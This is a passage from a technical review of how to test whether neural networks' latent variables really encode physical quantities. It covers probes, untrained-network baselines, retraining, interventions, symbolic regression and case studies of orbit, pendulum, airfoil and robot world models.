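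Mixtures are even harder to spot. A latent variable equal to a + b scores 0.95 for both a and b, so it looks like a good copy of whichever one the analyst tests first.

The remedy is to use data in which a and b vary independently. A probe retrained on z then explains none of the variance of b. The old probe, which predicts b as 0.9z, has an error variance of 1 + 0.81 = 1.81 on this data, so its R² is −0.81, worse than guessing the average. For the mixture, both scores fall from 0.95 to 0.5.

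If new experiments are impossible, the analyst can select recordings in which a is nearly constant and check whether z still follows b. With a fixed, b keeps a variance of 0.19, which is usually enough to see any relation. But this test only works for proxies that somebody has thought of and measured.

### What an untrained network already contains

A probe can also succeed because the quantity was already in the network's input. Cao and Song (2026) encountered this problem in *The norm, not the labels*, with networks that predict how plates with holes deform under load. The networks computed latent variables for every point of a plate, and their input at each point included a list of numbers describing the plate's geometry.

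In a side experiment, they tested whether a penalty that pushes latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution would make the vectors separate the plates more clearly by geometry. They divided 256 plates into four groups by geometry and calculated a separation score, which is near 0 when the groups overlap and near 1 when they are far apart. The score rose by 0.002 to 0.014 across the three training runs. They counted this as a negative result because they had decided beforehand to require a rise of at least 0.02 in every run.

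Cao and Song then measured untrained networks with random weights. These separated the groups better than the trained networks did, and a linear probe recovered the geometry description from them perfectly. The separation disappeared when they set the weights on the geometry input to zero, so the scores had measured that input rather than anything the networks had learned.

Random weights scramble an input but often keep most of its information, especially in a wide layer. So a probe's score is informative only when compared with the same probe's scores on an untrained network and on the raw input. A trained network can be useful without beating both baselines, since a good bottleneck is meant to discard some information. But if the untrained network scores as well, the probe's score is not evidence that the network learned the variable during training.

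### Choosing variables with the answer in hand

Using known quantities both to select latent variables and to test them causes a different problem. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) train a network to compress and predict videos of pendulums, chemical patterns and other systems. They then fit linear probes for the true positions, velocities and other variables, rank the latent dimensions by how well they match these variables, and keep the best. Two of their three measures of success compare the selected dimensions with the same true variables.

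For the double pendulum, the error of a linear fit to the true variables was 0.012, compared with 0.014 and 0.203 for two earlier methods. This is evidence that part of the latent space holds the state in a nearly affine form, but ranking the latent dimensions requires the true variables, so the result doesn't show that anyone could find that part without them. The error also doesn't cover the rejected dimensions, which may hold the lighting or the background.

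Selecting the best-matching latent variable can also produce a match by chance. With 100 latent variables unrelated to a quantity and 50 independent test cases, the best of them typically correlates with it at about 0.38. Choosing the variable on one set of runs and scoring it on another removes this effect.

In their other comparison with the truth, Yu and colleagues add up the mutual information between each latent variable and each true variable. Storing the angle twice would double its contribution, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean the variables are better separated. Nobody knows the true variables for an inflatable air dancer, a lava lamp or a flame. For these systems, they compare their estimated number of variables with 8, 8 and 24. They call these numbers ground truth but take them from Chen and colleagues' earlier work, so a match shows only that the two methods agree.

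### Training again from a new start

A researcher can test the latent variables without a known quantity to compare them with by retraining the network from new random weights, aligning the two sets of latent vectors and measuring the remaining difference. *Procrustes analysis* finds the rotation or reflection that brings one set closest to the other, while an affine alignment also allows stretching and shear. If a large difference remains after an affine alignment, at most one of the two runs can be an affine match to the physical variables, because two such matches would also be affine copies of each other.

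In *Physically Organized Latent Spaces in Unsupervised Autoencoders*, Tognaccini, Saetta and Iaccarino (2026) used both alignments on airflow around airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. They trained ordinary autoencoders with two latent variables, four times on each of three data sets, and aligned each run with a pair of physical variables. The first data set has 55 pressure distributions from a linear theory, covering five amounts of camber (the airfoil's curvature) and eleven angles of attack. The second is the exact frictionless flow around one symmetric airfoil at angles from 0 to 90 degrees. The third has 124 simulated turbulent flows around four airfoils of different thickness, including stall, in which the flow separates and lift drops.

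| Data | Physical variables | R² of linear fits | Error after rotation | Error after affine alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Angle, camber | 0.9999 or higher | 0.16–0.35 | 0.0001–0.003 |
| Exact frictionless flow | Angle, lift | 0.997–0.9995 | 0.10–0.16 | 0.03–0.05 |
| Turbulent flow with stall | Angle, drag | 0.86–0.94 | 0.41–0.46 | 0.30–0.37 |

The coordinates changed from run to run, but their relation to the physical variables was consistent. For the linear theory, the coordinates from every run were almost exactly an affine transformation of angle and camber. The match was weaker for the turbulent flows, though better than the last column may suggest, because the square of the affine error is roughly the share of variance that the fit leaves unexplained. An error of 0.30 therefore means that the latent variables account for about 91% of the variance in angle and drag.

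Some of these latent variables may match a physical variable only because they encode another one correlated with it. In the second data set only the angle varies, and lift is proportional to its sine, so a latent variable that stored only the angle would predict lift with an R² of 0.96. In the turbulent flows, the latent variables predicted drag much better (0.86 to 0.90) than thickness (0.13 to 0.29), although thickness was one of the two parameters that Tognaccini and colleagues varied. They suggest that the network organises flows by their physical effects, but acknowledge that part of the score for drag may come from the angle. Comparing airfoils at the same angle would settle this, because a latent space that encodes drag itself should still predict which airfoil has more drag.

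They also note that the arrangement of the latent space may depend on how they normalised the data and weighted the loss, and that they compared the autoencoders only with principal components, and only in some cases. In those cases, principal components gave much the same result, which suggests that the runs agreed because each followed the largest variations in the data.

Training the network again from different random starts detects results that depend on the start, but not biases that all runs share. In *Physics from Video*, for example, the estimates of pendulum length agreed with each other, but all of them were too high.

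### Changing the constraint

To detect a shared bias, a researcher has to vary its possible sources, such as the width of the layer, the strength of a penalty, the schedule by which a mask switches variables off, the sensors and their units, or the range and correlation of the physical parameters. A latent variable that changes when one of these settings changes is suspect, like the one that changed with a sensor's units in the earlier nested dropout example.

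Miles, Carbone and colleagues varied several of these settings in *Machine learning of Kondo physics using variational autoencoders and symbolic regression* (2021). Their data are simulated spectra of a quantum impurity, such as a quantum dot, coupled to surrounding electrons. Each spectrum describes the impurity's response to gaining or losing an electron at 333 energies. Three parameters determine the spectra in the smaller data set: the energy ε_d of an electron on the impurity, the repulsion U between two electrons there, and the strength Γ of the coupling to the surroundings. In the larger set, temperature and magnetic field also affect the spectra.

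The number of active latent variables in the published figures depends partly on the penalty Miles and colleagues chose. As they strengthened it, the number fell from four to three to two for three-parameter spectra, and from six to five to four for five-parameter spectra. The number matched the parameter count near the point where reconstruction began to worsen, but the latent variables there didn't correspond one-to-one to the parameters. For their main analysis, they used a stronger penalty that left only two and three active variables, respectively. These were easier to interpret, but the decoder lost small side peaks in the spectra.

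The arrangement of the spectra was more robust. The researchers drew two data sets independently, trained a network on each, and passed the same spectra through both. Paths that were continuous in one latent space remained continuous in the other, and a path with a single jump kept that jump. This is some evidence for the *same information* grade, though not for any particular coordinates. The researchers also trained several networks and presented the one with the fewest active variables and the simplest latent space. They show two of the others, which had a similar but less tidy structure.

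One latent variable followed the logarithm of the *Kondo temperature*, the energy scale that sets the width of a spectrum's central peak. Miles and colleagues attribute the logarithm to their energy grid, which they spaced logarithmically near zero so that the network could resolve very narrow peaks. Retraining on a different grid would test that explanation.

Removing a constraint can be equally informative. LyTimeT penalises any growth in a certain squared length in the latent space from one step to the next. In a motion that repeats exactly, a length that never grows can't shrink either, because it has to return to its starting value. The penalty therefore favours orbits on which that length is constant, such as ellipses, so an elliptical orbit in this latent space would be weak evidence about the system. But the readout of known variables hardly depended on the penalty. Removing it lowered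 the average mutual information score from 0.84 to 0.80.

A variable that changes under a new setting may still be physical. A strong penalty can remove a real quantity that has little effect on the data, and a poor sensor can hide one. Comparing settings is useful when the network reconstructs or predicts equally well under each.

### Moving one latent variable

A probe may find a quantity that the decoder never uses. To learn what a latent variable does, a researcher can encode a real state, change that variable alone, decode the result and measure the output, for example by locating the rod in the image. If the variable represents angular velocity, raising it should change how far the rod moves between two frames without changing its angle in the first.

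The effect of changing one latent variable also depends on the latent variables held fixed. Suppose that z₁ = θ and z₂ = ω + θ. A probe would correctly show that z₁ is the angle. But raising z₁ by 0.1 while holding z₂ fixed also lowers ω by 0.1, because ω = z₂ − z₁. Intervention therefore tests the whole set of latent variables. If each one changes only one physical variable, and equal steps always produce equal changes, the set matches the physical variables up to order, scale and a constant offset.

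Miles and colleagues used this test informally. Raising their first latent variable made the central peak broader and flatter, as a higher Kondo temperature should. Reversing the sign of the second roughly mirrored the spectrum about zero energy. They also plotted each generated spectrum next to the real one with the closest latent vector, which is a valuable control because a decoder produces output for every point of the latent space, including points that correspond to no real state. The extra latent directions in Frohnert and colleagues' electron chains corresponded to no real states.

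Tognaccini and colleagues ran a quantitative version of this test. They first trained two latent variables on frictionless flows, then added a third while training on frictionless and viscous flows together and holding the first two to their earlier values. They expected the third to capture the effect of viscosity. For one airfoil at an angle of 10 degrees, setting the third variable to zero gave the frictionless pressure distribution. Restoring it changed the pressure by an amount that agreed well with Xfoil, a program that calculates the effect of viscosity by a separate method.

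The agreement supports the size and shape of the correction. It is weaker evidence about whether a network would separate viscosity unaided, since the training procedure imposed the separation. The researchers had also simulated this combination of airfoil, angle and flow conditions for their database. A harder test would set the third variable to a value between the simulated ones and compare the result with a new simulation.

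Changing a latent variable tests the decoder. The complementary experiment is to change the apparatus, for instance by lengthening the pendulum's rod, and check that only one latent variable in the encoder's output changes. This takes more work, but it directly tests the link between the latent variables and the physical system.

### Leaving the training range

Some artefacts can't be detected from the training data alone. If a pendulum never swings beyond 0.25 radians, θ and sin θ differ by about 1% at most, so hardly any probe could distinguish a latent variable that stores θ from one that stores sin θ. At 1.5 radians, sin θ is a third smaller than θ. Testing on larger swings can therefore show whether the latent variable matches an affine function of the angle or a curved one.

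Cao and Song give an example in which extrapolation showed that a network's accuracy depended on a numerical setting. A finite-element simulation divides a solid into a mesh of small elements, and refining the mesh should hardly change the answer. Their three-dimensional networks were trained on meshes with elements between 0.058 and 0.091 units in size. On a mesh with elements of about 0.037 units, the displacement error of the network trained without solved examples increased by a factor of 8.6.

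The predictions still had roughly the right shape, but they were too small. Multiplying each one by the factor that minimised its energy, typically 1.23, lowered the error from 0.258 to 0.083. Cao and Song suspect the cause is a step in the network that multiplies its output by the largest force on any mesh point. That force shrinks as the mesh gets finer, although the physical load stays the same. Within the training range, the network had learned to compensate for this. They have not yet tested this explanation by changing the step.

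When a model fails outside its training range, the encoder may still compute the right variable, and the fault may be in the decoder or the step function. Probing the latent variables on the new data shows whether the encoder is at fault. Success can also mislead if the new range doesn't distinguish the right variable from a similar one. For example, swings smaller than those in training would be outside the range, but they would not distinguish θ from sin θ, because the two are nearly equal at small angles.

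### Fitting a formula

A short formula for a latent variable gives it a meaning that can be checked elsewhere. If the formula describes a physical quantity up to a constant factor and a shift, the variable is an affine function of that quantity.

For the quantum impurity, theory gives

ln T_K = ½ ln(UΓ/2) + (π/2) · ε_d(ε_d + U)/(UΓ),

where T_K is the Kondo temperature. Miles and colleagues ran a symbolic regression for each latent variable, using the ratios U/Γ, ε_d/U and ε_d/Γ and basic arithmetic. For the first variable it consistently found

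ε_d(ε_d + U)/(UΓ),

which is the second term of the theoretical expression without its constant factor. The network had never received the three parameters, so this is an impressive result. But the formula's correlation with the latent variable was 0.77, compared with 0.96 for the full logarithm of T_K. In terms of explained variance, that is 59% against 92%. The search could not express the missing logarithm with the operations it had. When the researchers allowed logarithms and the parameters themselves, it tended to find the missing factors but added unrelated terms. Someone who didn't already know the theory would have had trouble telling which terms to keep.

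The formula for the second latent variable depended on which data the fit included. The researchers expected (U + 2ε_d)/Γ, a measure of the asymmetry between adding and removing an electron. Over the full range, the search selected ε_d/(U + Γ), which correlated better with the latent variable. It found the expected formula only after they restricted the fit to values between −0.5 and 0.5.

A symmetry argument can help choose between the two formulas. The impurity is symmetric when ε_d = −U/2, and its spectrum is then its own mirror image, so a measure of asymmetry should have the same value at every such point. The expected formula is always zero there, but the better-fitting one equals −0.25 when U = Γ and −0.45 when U = 9Γ, so it can't be a measure of asymmetry.

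Fitted exponents also need careful interpretation. At zero angle of attack, Tognaccini and colleagues found that their third latent variable was proportional to the −0.25 power of the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less. The fit had an R² of 0.997 but covered only three finite Reynolds numbers. If the encoder had stored the square of the variable, the exponent would have been −0.5. They note that the exponent is a property of the learned coordinate and may not be unique.

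### An unknown function of the right quantity

*Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks* (Wetzel, Melko and colleagues, 2020) has the same ambiguity. A *Siamese network* applies the same encoder f to two observations x and x′ and predicts whether they belong together, for instance because they show the same planet at different times. Here f(x) is a single number, and the predicted probability that the observations don't belong together depends only on (f(x) − f(x′))². The easiest way for the network to succeed is to learn an f that stays constant along an orbit.

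The researchers then fitted polynomials to f(x). In the table, accuracy is the share of correct decisions on new pairs, and R² is the score of a quadratic polynomial on new data.

| Observations | Accuracy | Quantity found | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events seen by moving observers | 92% | Spacetime interval | 0.989 |
| The same, with the interval fixed | 57% | None | – |
| Planet orbiting a star | 97% | Angular momentum | 0.994 |
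| The same, with angular momentum fixed | 99% | Energy | 0.908 |
| Electric and magnetic fields E and B seen by moving observers | 94% | E·B | 0.990 |
| The same, with E·B fixed | 92% | E² − B² | 0.996 |

Fixing the first quantity and retraining the network tests for a second. With angular momentum fixed, the network still recognised orbits, so it had to be using something else. With the interval fixed, it did little better than guessing, as expected if there is no other invariant. Wetzel and colleagues caution that a network too weak to learn an existing invariant would fail in the same way.

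In an appendix, they note that the bottleneck generally holds h(Q), where Q is the conserved quantity and h is an unknown function. Any one-to-one h preserves the information about which observations belong together. The polynomial fits worked because h was close to a straight line, which nothing in the task guarantees. Comparing derivatives avoids the problem. For an orbit with angular momentum L = x·v_y − y·v_x, a latent variable f = h(L) has

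∂f/∂x = h′(L) · v_y and ∂f/∂v_y = h′(L) · x.

Their ratio is v_y/x for every h, as long as h′(L) is not zero. An analyst can therefore check for angular momentum without knowing h, but the check confirms only that f is some function of L.

The search for the energy shows two more ways a formula can go wrong. Ordinary polynomials failed because the energy contains 1/r, where r is the distance from the star. The fit succeeded only after the researchers added 1/r to the inputs, which they knew to do because they already knew the formula for the energy. With this input, a fourth-degree polynomial scored 0.95 on the data used for the fit but −0.04 on new data, so without a held-out set it would have looked better than the quadratic. The quadratic contained an angular momentum term about as large as its energy term. This did no harm in those data, where angular momentum was constant, but the formula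 would be wrong for a planet with a different angular momentum.

### A protocol in order of cost

The steps below are ordered from those that need only a trained network to those that need new experiments. Failing a step lowers the grade that a researcher can claim, and the later steps are worth doing only if the earlier results still support some claim. If no quantity is known in advance, the second and third steps can't be done, and the claim rests entirely on the others.

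1. Before examining the latent variables, write down the thresholds for success and which training runs will count.
2. Probe each latent variable alone and all of them together on held-out runs, and predict the latent variables from the known quantities as well. Repeat the probes on the raw input and on an untrained network.
3. Hold each likely proxy nearly constant in the existing data and repeat the probes.
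4. Change one latent variable at a time, stay close to encoded real states, and measure the decoded output independently.
5. Fit a short formula on part of the data and score it on the rest. Reject it if it violates a known symmetry or fails in a limit that theory can solve.
6. Retrain from several random starts, align the runs and report all of them, including the untidy ones.
7. Retrain with other widths, penalties, mask schedules, sensor units and selections of the data. Compare only networks that still perform well.
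8. Collect new data in which correlated quantities vary independently, one physical setting changes at a time, and the system leaves the range of the training data.

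## Do large predictive models form physical variables?

Most of the networks described so far had only a few latent variables, or a penalty that kept the number small, because their designers wanted to interpret the variables. Large predictive models have hundreds of internal numbers for each input, and their training usually rewards only good predictions. They might still form physical variables if using them is the easiest way to predict well.

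In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this with simulated planets. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position in a sequence of planetary positions. The model had 109 million parameters and was trained on ten million sequences, each from a different solar system. In solar systems it had not seen during training, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999.

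The researchers then *fine-tuned* the network, which means that they trained it further on a new task, here to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that already used the force to predict positions should have needed few examples. For the planets of our own Solar System, with 1% of the true forces as examples, its predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 10,000 simulated solar systems and used symbolic regression to look for a formula behind its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five did not contain the distance at all.

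Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if the predictions follow no simple law, the best fit will change from sample to sample. These formulas therefore don't mean that the network holds five laws of gravity. The search recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search itself worked.

However, that comparison model had an advantage. A planet's mass cancels from its own acceleration, so its orbit hardly reveals the mass. A planet like Jupiter shifts its sun by about 0.005 of the Earth–Sun distance, but the transformer received positions in bins 0.014 of that distance wide. The simulations also left out the planets' pull on each other. The transformer therefore probably could not work out the masses of such planets in a new solar system. This doesn't explain its poor force predictions in our own Solar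 System, because the masses of the planet and the Sun are constant along any one orbit, so the strength of the force depends only on the distance between them.

### Testing a network by retraining it

Vafa and colleagues' main test, the *inductive-bias probe*, uses many functions of a planet's state, not only force. An inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to produce some solutions rather than others that fit the same examples. To measure it, the researchers propose a set of state variables and generate many small data sets in which the answer depends only on the state. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each data set, then compare each copy's predictions for different new inputs. If the network uses the proposed state, each copy should make the same prediction for two inputs with the same state, and often different predictions for two inputs with different states.

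In a simpler example, a walker moves along a line of five positions, and the input is a list of its moves. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end one step right of the start. The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1 and fine-tune the network on a few lists, each labelled by its final position. A network that tracks the position will give both lists the same label, even if it was fine-tuned on only one of them.

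The probe gives two scores, each with a best value of 1. The first measures how well a model treats equal states alike, and the second how well it tells different states apart. A transformer trained on the walker's moves scored 0.48 and 0.68, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a memory forward from step to step, scored 0.78 and 0.92. On the board game Othello, a trained transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one that started from random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict Othello moves therefore did not make the transformer rely more on the state of the board when it learned new tasks.

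Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks had instead learned which next moves were legal. When they fine-tuned a network to output the Othello board, the board it produced was often wrong but had the right set of legal next moves. The network had been trained only to output a legal move, so its training did little to make it distinguish boards with the same legal moves.

For the planets, the researchers built 100 small data sets from linear functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The transformer again did badly, giving similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The probe only compares states with one another, so it doesn't depend on the coordinates in which the network stores them, and an overlooked reparametrisation can't explain the failure.

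### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network represented position. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers. These numbers were random at first, so neighbouring bins started out no more alike than distant ones. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents position this poorly can't calculate distances accurately, let alone 1/r².

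More data improves the map, but finer bins increase the amount of data needed. In experiments with simple sine waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map's error, 1 − R², was roughly proportional to V^1.33/D^1.15, where V is the number of bins and D is the amount of data. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the error the same.

They then trained new transformers on plain coordinates, using a simpler data set with one planet per sun and the same gravitational strength throughout. Small errors now built up as the network continued an orbit from its own predictions, so planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With the best noise level, it was more accurate at every amount of data than the best network with bins.

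A third change, to the number of past positions the network receives, affected which variables it formed. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and the quantities that describe an orbit's ellipse, such as its two half-widths. The table gives the best R² in any layer.

| Past positions | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With two positions, the network has little else to work with than the force. For a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

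next position ≈ 2 · (current position) − (previous position) + Δt² · (acceleration).

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line. The third term bends the path towards the sun through the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. For a circular orbit of radius 1 with Δt = 0.2, in units where gravity causes an acceleration of 1 at that distance, a straight line misses the next position by 0.04, which is Δt² times the acceleration. The network has to compute that correction to predict well.

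Noise makes this method unreliable. If each recorded coordinate has a typical error of 0.01, the straight-line estimate has an error of about 0.022, more than half the size of the correction. With 100 positions, a network can fit the whole ellipse and average out much of the noise. Longer contexts gave more accurate predictions, so anyone who chose the network by its accuracy would have chosen one that fits the ellipse.

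A network that learns the ellipse has still learned some physics, since astronomers also describe planets by their orbits. The force becomes the better choice when conditions change. If a second star passed by, the planet would leave its ellipse, but the forces from the two stars could still be added at each point. Limiting the network to two positions also builds in part of the answer, that the law needs only a position and a velocity.

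Liu and colleagues used probes to look for the force in their network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested what their network could do with it. The probe result of 0.999 shows that the force is easy to extract from the short-context network, but not that this network would pass the inductive-bias probe.

### Predicting latent variables

The orbit models predict measurements. A *joint-embedding world model* predicts its own latent variables instead. Its encoder E turns each video frame o into a latent vector z, and a predictor P estimates the next latent vector from the current one and the action a that a robot or player takes:

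zₜ = E(oₜ), ẑₜ₊₁ = P(zₜ, aₜ), loss = |ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁|².

Without a decoder, the encoder can bring this loss to zero by giving every frame the same latent vector, a failure known as *collapse*.

One remedy is sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation (SIGReg), the penalty LeJEPA uses to push its latent vectors towards a standard Gaussian. SIGReg projects a batch of latent vectors onto many random directions and measures how far the distribution of values along each direction is from a standard normal. Klindt and colleagues prove that such a model recovers the true variables, but their proof assumes, among other things, that the model has exactly as many latent variables as there are true ones.

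*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which SIGReg prevented collapse but the model still missed the object the task depends on. A white ball bounces around a box by itself, and a red ball moves only when the player pushes it. The task is to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one. The researchers trained LeWorldModel, a published joint-embedding model, on this scene with 128 latent variables. They compared distances between latent vectors with distances between ball positions. The rank correlation was 0.42 for the white ball and almost exactly zero for the red one. Planned actions brought the red ball to a target four steps away in 1.1% of trials.

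The encoder can leave out the red ball without raising the loss, because the loss measures errors only in what the encoder has stored. SIGReg requires the latent vectors to vary, but encoding the white ball can provide that variation.

Zhu and colleagues repaired the model with labels, which were sines and cosines calculated from the balls' positions and sizes. During training, a small extra network had to recover these labels from each latent vector. For several identical balls, they summed the numbers so that the balls' order didn't matter. The red ball's correlation rose to 0.43 and the success rate to 92.4%, while the white ball's correlation fell to 0.33.

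The latent vector may still encode the position when the correlation is near zero, because the position could change the vector without changing distances much. In two robot tasks the correlation was close to zero with and without labels, yet between 66% and 90% of plans succeeded. For the balls, the distances alone were enough to cause the failure. The planner searches for actions whose predicted latent vector is closest to the goal's, so it can't aim a ball that hardly affects that distance.

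### What a model has to predict

Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, studied how the training targets determine which quantities are stored. In their simulation, called PokeWorld, a robot finger pushes an object whose mass m, drag γ and stiffness k change from one episode to the next. The object always looks the same, so these parameters show only in what happens. Away from the walls, its velocity v obeys

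m dv/dt = f − γmv,

where f is the contact force, equal to k·d^(3/2) when the finger presses in by a distance d. A heavy object gains less speed from a push. Drag slows a gliding object at a rate that doesn't depend on its mass. Stiffness makes the contact force peak higher and for a shorter time but hardly changes the motion.

The researchers trained small world models, with about five million adjustable numbers each, that differed in what they received and what they had to predict. Linear probes then tried to read each parameter from the models' internal state. The table gives the R² on new episodes. (The mass and stiffness scores are for their logarithms.)

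| Received | Predicted | Mass | Drag | Stiffness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | Future latent vectors | 0.13 | 0.07 | −0.03 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | Future latent vectors | 0.21 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Video | Future latent vectors, touch | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| Video, finger motion, touch | Future latent vectors, finger motion, touch | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

Training the model to predict a touch sensor's readings helped it represent stiffness, even when it never received those readings as input. Supplying the readings only as input did not help. Encoding a parameter lowers the prediction error only if that information changes the best prediction, and stiffness changes the touch readings but barely changes the video.

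A low score could also mean that the recordings don't contain enough information about the parameter. To check, Tan and colleagues trained a separate network on the same kind of recordings, with the true values as labels. It reached 0.78 for stiffness and 0.41 for drag. A linear probe could therefore recover only part of the available information from the model in the last row. Drag was hard to estimate even for the network trained with labels, because these recordings mostly show contact and drag is clearest when the object glides freely.

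How far ahead a model predicts matters for the same reason. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so an error of 0.1 in the velocity shifts the next position by only 0.005 but the position 16 steps later by up to 0.08. In video-only models with one setting of the SIGReg penalty, adding predictions 4 and 16 steps ahead to the next-step prediction raised the R² for velocity from 0.30 to 0.64.

On recordings of real robots, the usual training objective, predicting only latent vectors, removed information about force that the network held at the start. A probe recovered the current force from an untrained network with an R² of 0.91, because force was one of the network's inputs. After training, the R² was −0.16. When the network also had to predict force and the robot's pose, the R² was 0.88.

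### Labels put the variable there

The model that predicted touch, which a robot records anyway, had to form something related to stiffness by itself. *Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the physical quantities themselves as training targets. Its model, PSG-JEPA, has the same encoder and predictor as LeWorldModel. During training, one small extra network learns to recover the robot's recorded state from each latent vector, including its joint angles and the position and orientation of its gripper. Another learns to recover the change in joint angles from a pair of latent vectors. The researchers discard both networks after training.

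Without these labels, probes could barely read the gripper's yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis, from the latent vector. The correlation r with the true yaw was at most 0.11, and it rose to 0.98 with the labels. This result is useful for engineering and shows that the images contain the yaw, but it is not evidence that prediction leads a model to discover yaw, because the labels supplied that variable. Yan and colleagues also report that the correlation for gripper velocity, which was not a label, rose from 0.44 to 0.69 with a linear probe. But velocity is the difference between the gripper's states at two moments, and those states were labels.

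The plain model learned to encode some quantities without labels, such as how far the gripper was open (correlation 0.93). Its training had therefore led it to encode some parts of the robot's state well and others poorly.

Their comparison of the two kinds of label is more surprising. The table gives the average correlation of linear probes for the robot's state and the success rate of a planner trained briefly on the frozen latent vectors.

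| Labels during training | Readout of state | Planning success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 80.7% |
| State only | 0.93 | 81.3% |
| Joint-angle changes only | 0.69 | 93.3% |
| Both | 0.94 | 95.0% |

State labels made the state much easier to read with a probe but hardly helped the planner. Labels for changes helped the planner a great deal, even though the state stayed about as hard to read as before. Someone choosing between these two models by probe score alone would have picked the one that was worse for planning.

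### Readable and used

A quantity is *readable* if a probe can recover it from the latent variables. A model *uses* the quantity if the model's output depends on it, and uses it correctly if that dependence matches the physics. A quantity can be readable without being used, and vice versa.

For example, an object with speed v and drag γ glides a distance of v/γ before it stops. Suppose one model stores v and γ but forecasts the distance by multiplying v by a fixed number. A probe can recover γ perfectly, even though the forecast doesn't depend on it. Suppose another model stores v and the stopping distance s. Its forecasts are correct for every value of γ, but a linear probe can't recover γ, because γ = v/s is not a linear function of v and s.

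Tan and colleagues measured how much a model uses a parameter by changing that parameter and comparing the change in the model's forecast with the change in the simulation. The ratio of the two changes is 1 if the forecast responds correctly and 0 if it doesn't respond. For free glides, the model that received and predicted every sensor had a ratio of 1.04 for drag, although a linear probe recovered drag from it much less well than the labelled network did. Another model was trained with extra targets that revealed each parameter directly. A probe recovered drag from it almost perfectly, but the model forecast longer glides for higher drag, when higher drag actually shortens them.

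Mass showed a similar gap. The extra targets raised the R² for mass from 0.10 to 0.48, but the ratio for the effect of a push rose only from 0.05 to 0.23, and the error in the predicted effect did not fall. Tan and colleagues then froze this model and trained new output networks on its internal state. A network trained to predict future latent vectors had an error of 0.34, where 1 is the error from predicting no effect, and one trained to predict the effect of the push directly had an error of 0.19. The internal state therefore contained much of the information needed to predict the effect, but the usual training target had kept the output from using it.

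In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) propose a stricter standard. Let r be the map from the true state s to the latent vector, f the true law and f̂ the learned one. They call a model *faithful* if different states always have different latent vectors and, for every state and action a,

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)).

Encoding the state and then predicting must give the same result as letting the real system move and then encoding it. A model can do this in any coordinates, so its latent variables don't have to be angles or velocities. To measure the second condition, the researchers let the model run ahead in its latent space and compute the R² between its forecasts and the encoded observations. They also use probes to check that the latent space still encodes the state, because a latent space that stores almost nothing can be easy to predict.

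Tests of three published world models on simple tasks, including a cart that must swing a pole upright, showed that reward, the usual measure of success, was a poor indicator of how well a model had learned the dynamics. One version of TD-MPC2, which received a single image and the true velocities, earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned with the full state as input. Yet its latent forecasts 30 steps ahead had an R² of only 0.05. LeWorldModel's forecasts from images had an R² of 0.97 ten steps ahead, but it earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when it received the state.

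Velocity was again harder to recover than position. Across the tasks, the probe error for positions was, in most conditions, at most 7% of the error with shuffled answers. For velocities, it was 3% to 22%. Supplying the true velocities improved forecasts for two of the three models, but models that received the full state still forecast better.

Another experiment shows that an invertible change of variables can make a model fail, even though it loses no information. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider passed the true state through fixed, invertible, nonlinear layers before giving it to the models. LeWorldModel solved the cart task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three. An ideal encoder could undo the layers, but training didn't produce one.

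These models are small and the tasks simple, as the researchers acknowledge, so the results show that a model can succeed without accurately representing the physics, but not that every world model lacks an accurate representation.

### A quantity without a variable

Even a quantity that a model represents well may have no latent variable of its own. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) examined large video networks, including V-JEPA 2, a joint-embedding model. They found that the direction of motion was spread over many dimensions, although two are enough to represent an angle. Changing one internal number will barely affect a quantity spread out this way. As Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out, the study concerns encoders that process videos and doesn't test forecasts.

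A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to look for better units in a network that has already been trained. It rewrites each internal vector h as a baseline plus a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + z_m f_m.

The dictionary has more directions than h has numbers, but only a few of the strengths z₁, …, z_m are non-zero for any one input. Each direction with its strength is called a feature. This constraint on the strengths is meant to separate a feature such as "shock wave here" from others that share the same internal numbers. The original network stays frozen, so the constraint affects only how its latent space is described. The constraint also brings back the old assumption that the relevant quantities are absent most of the time.

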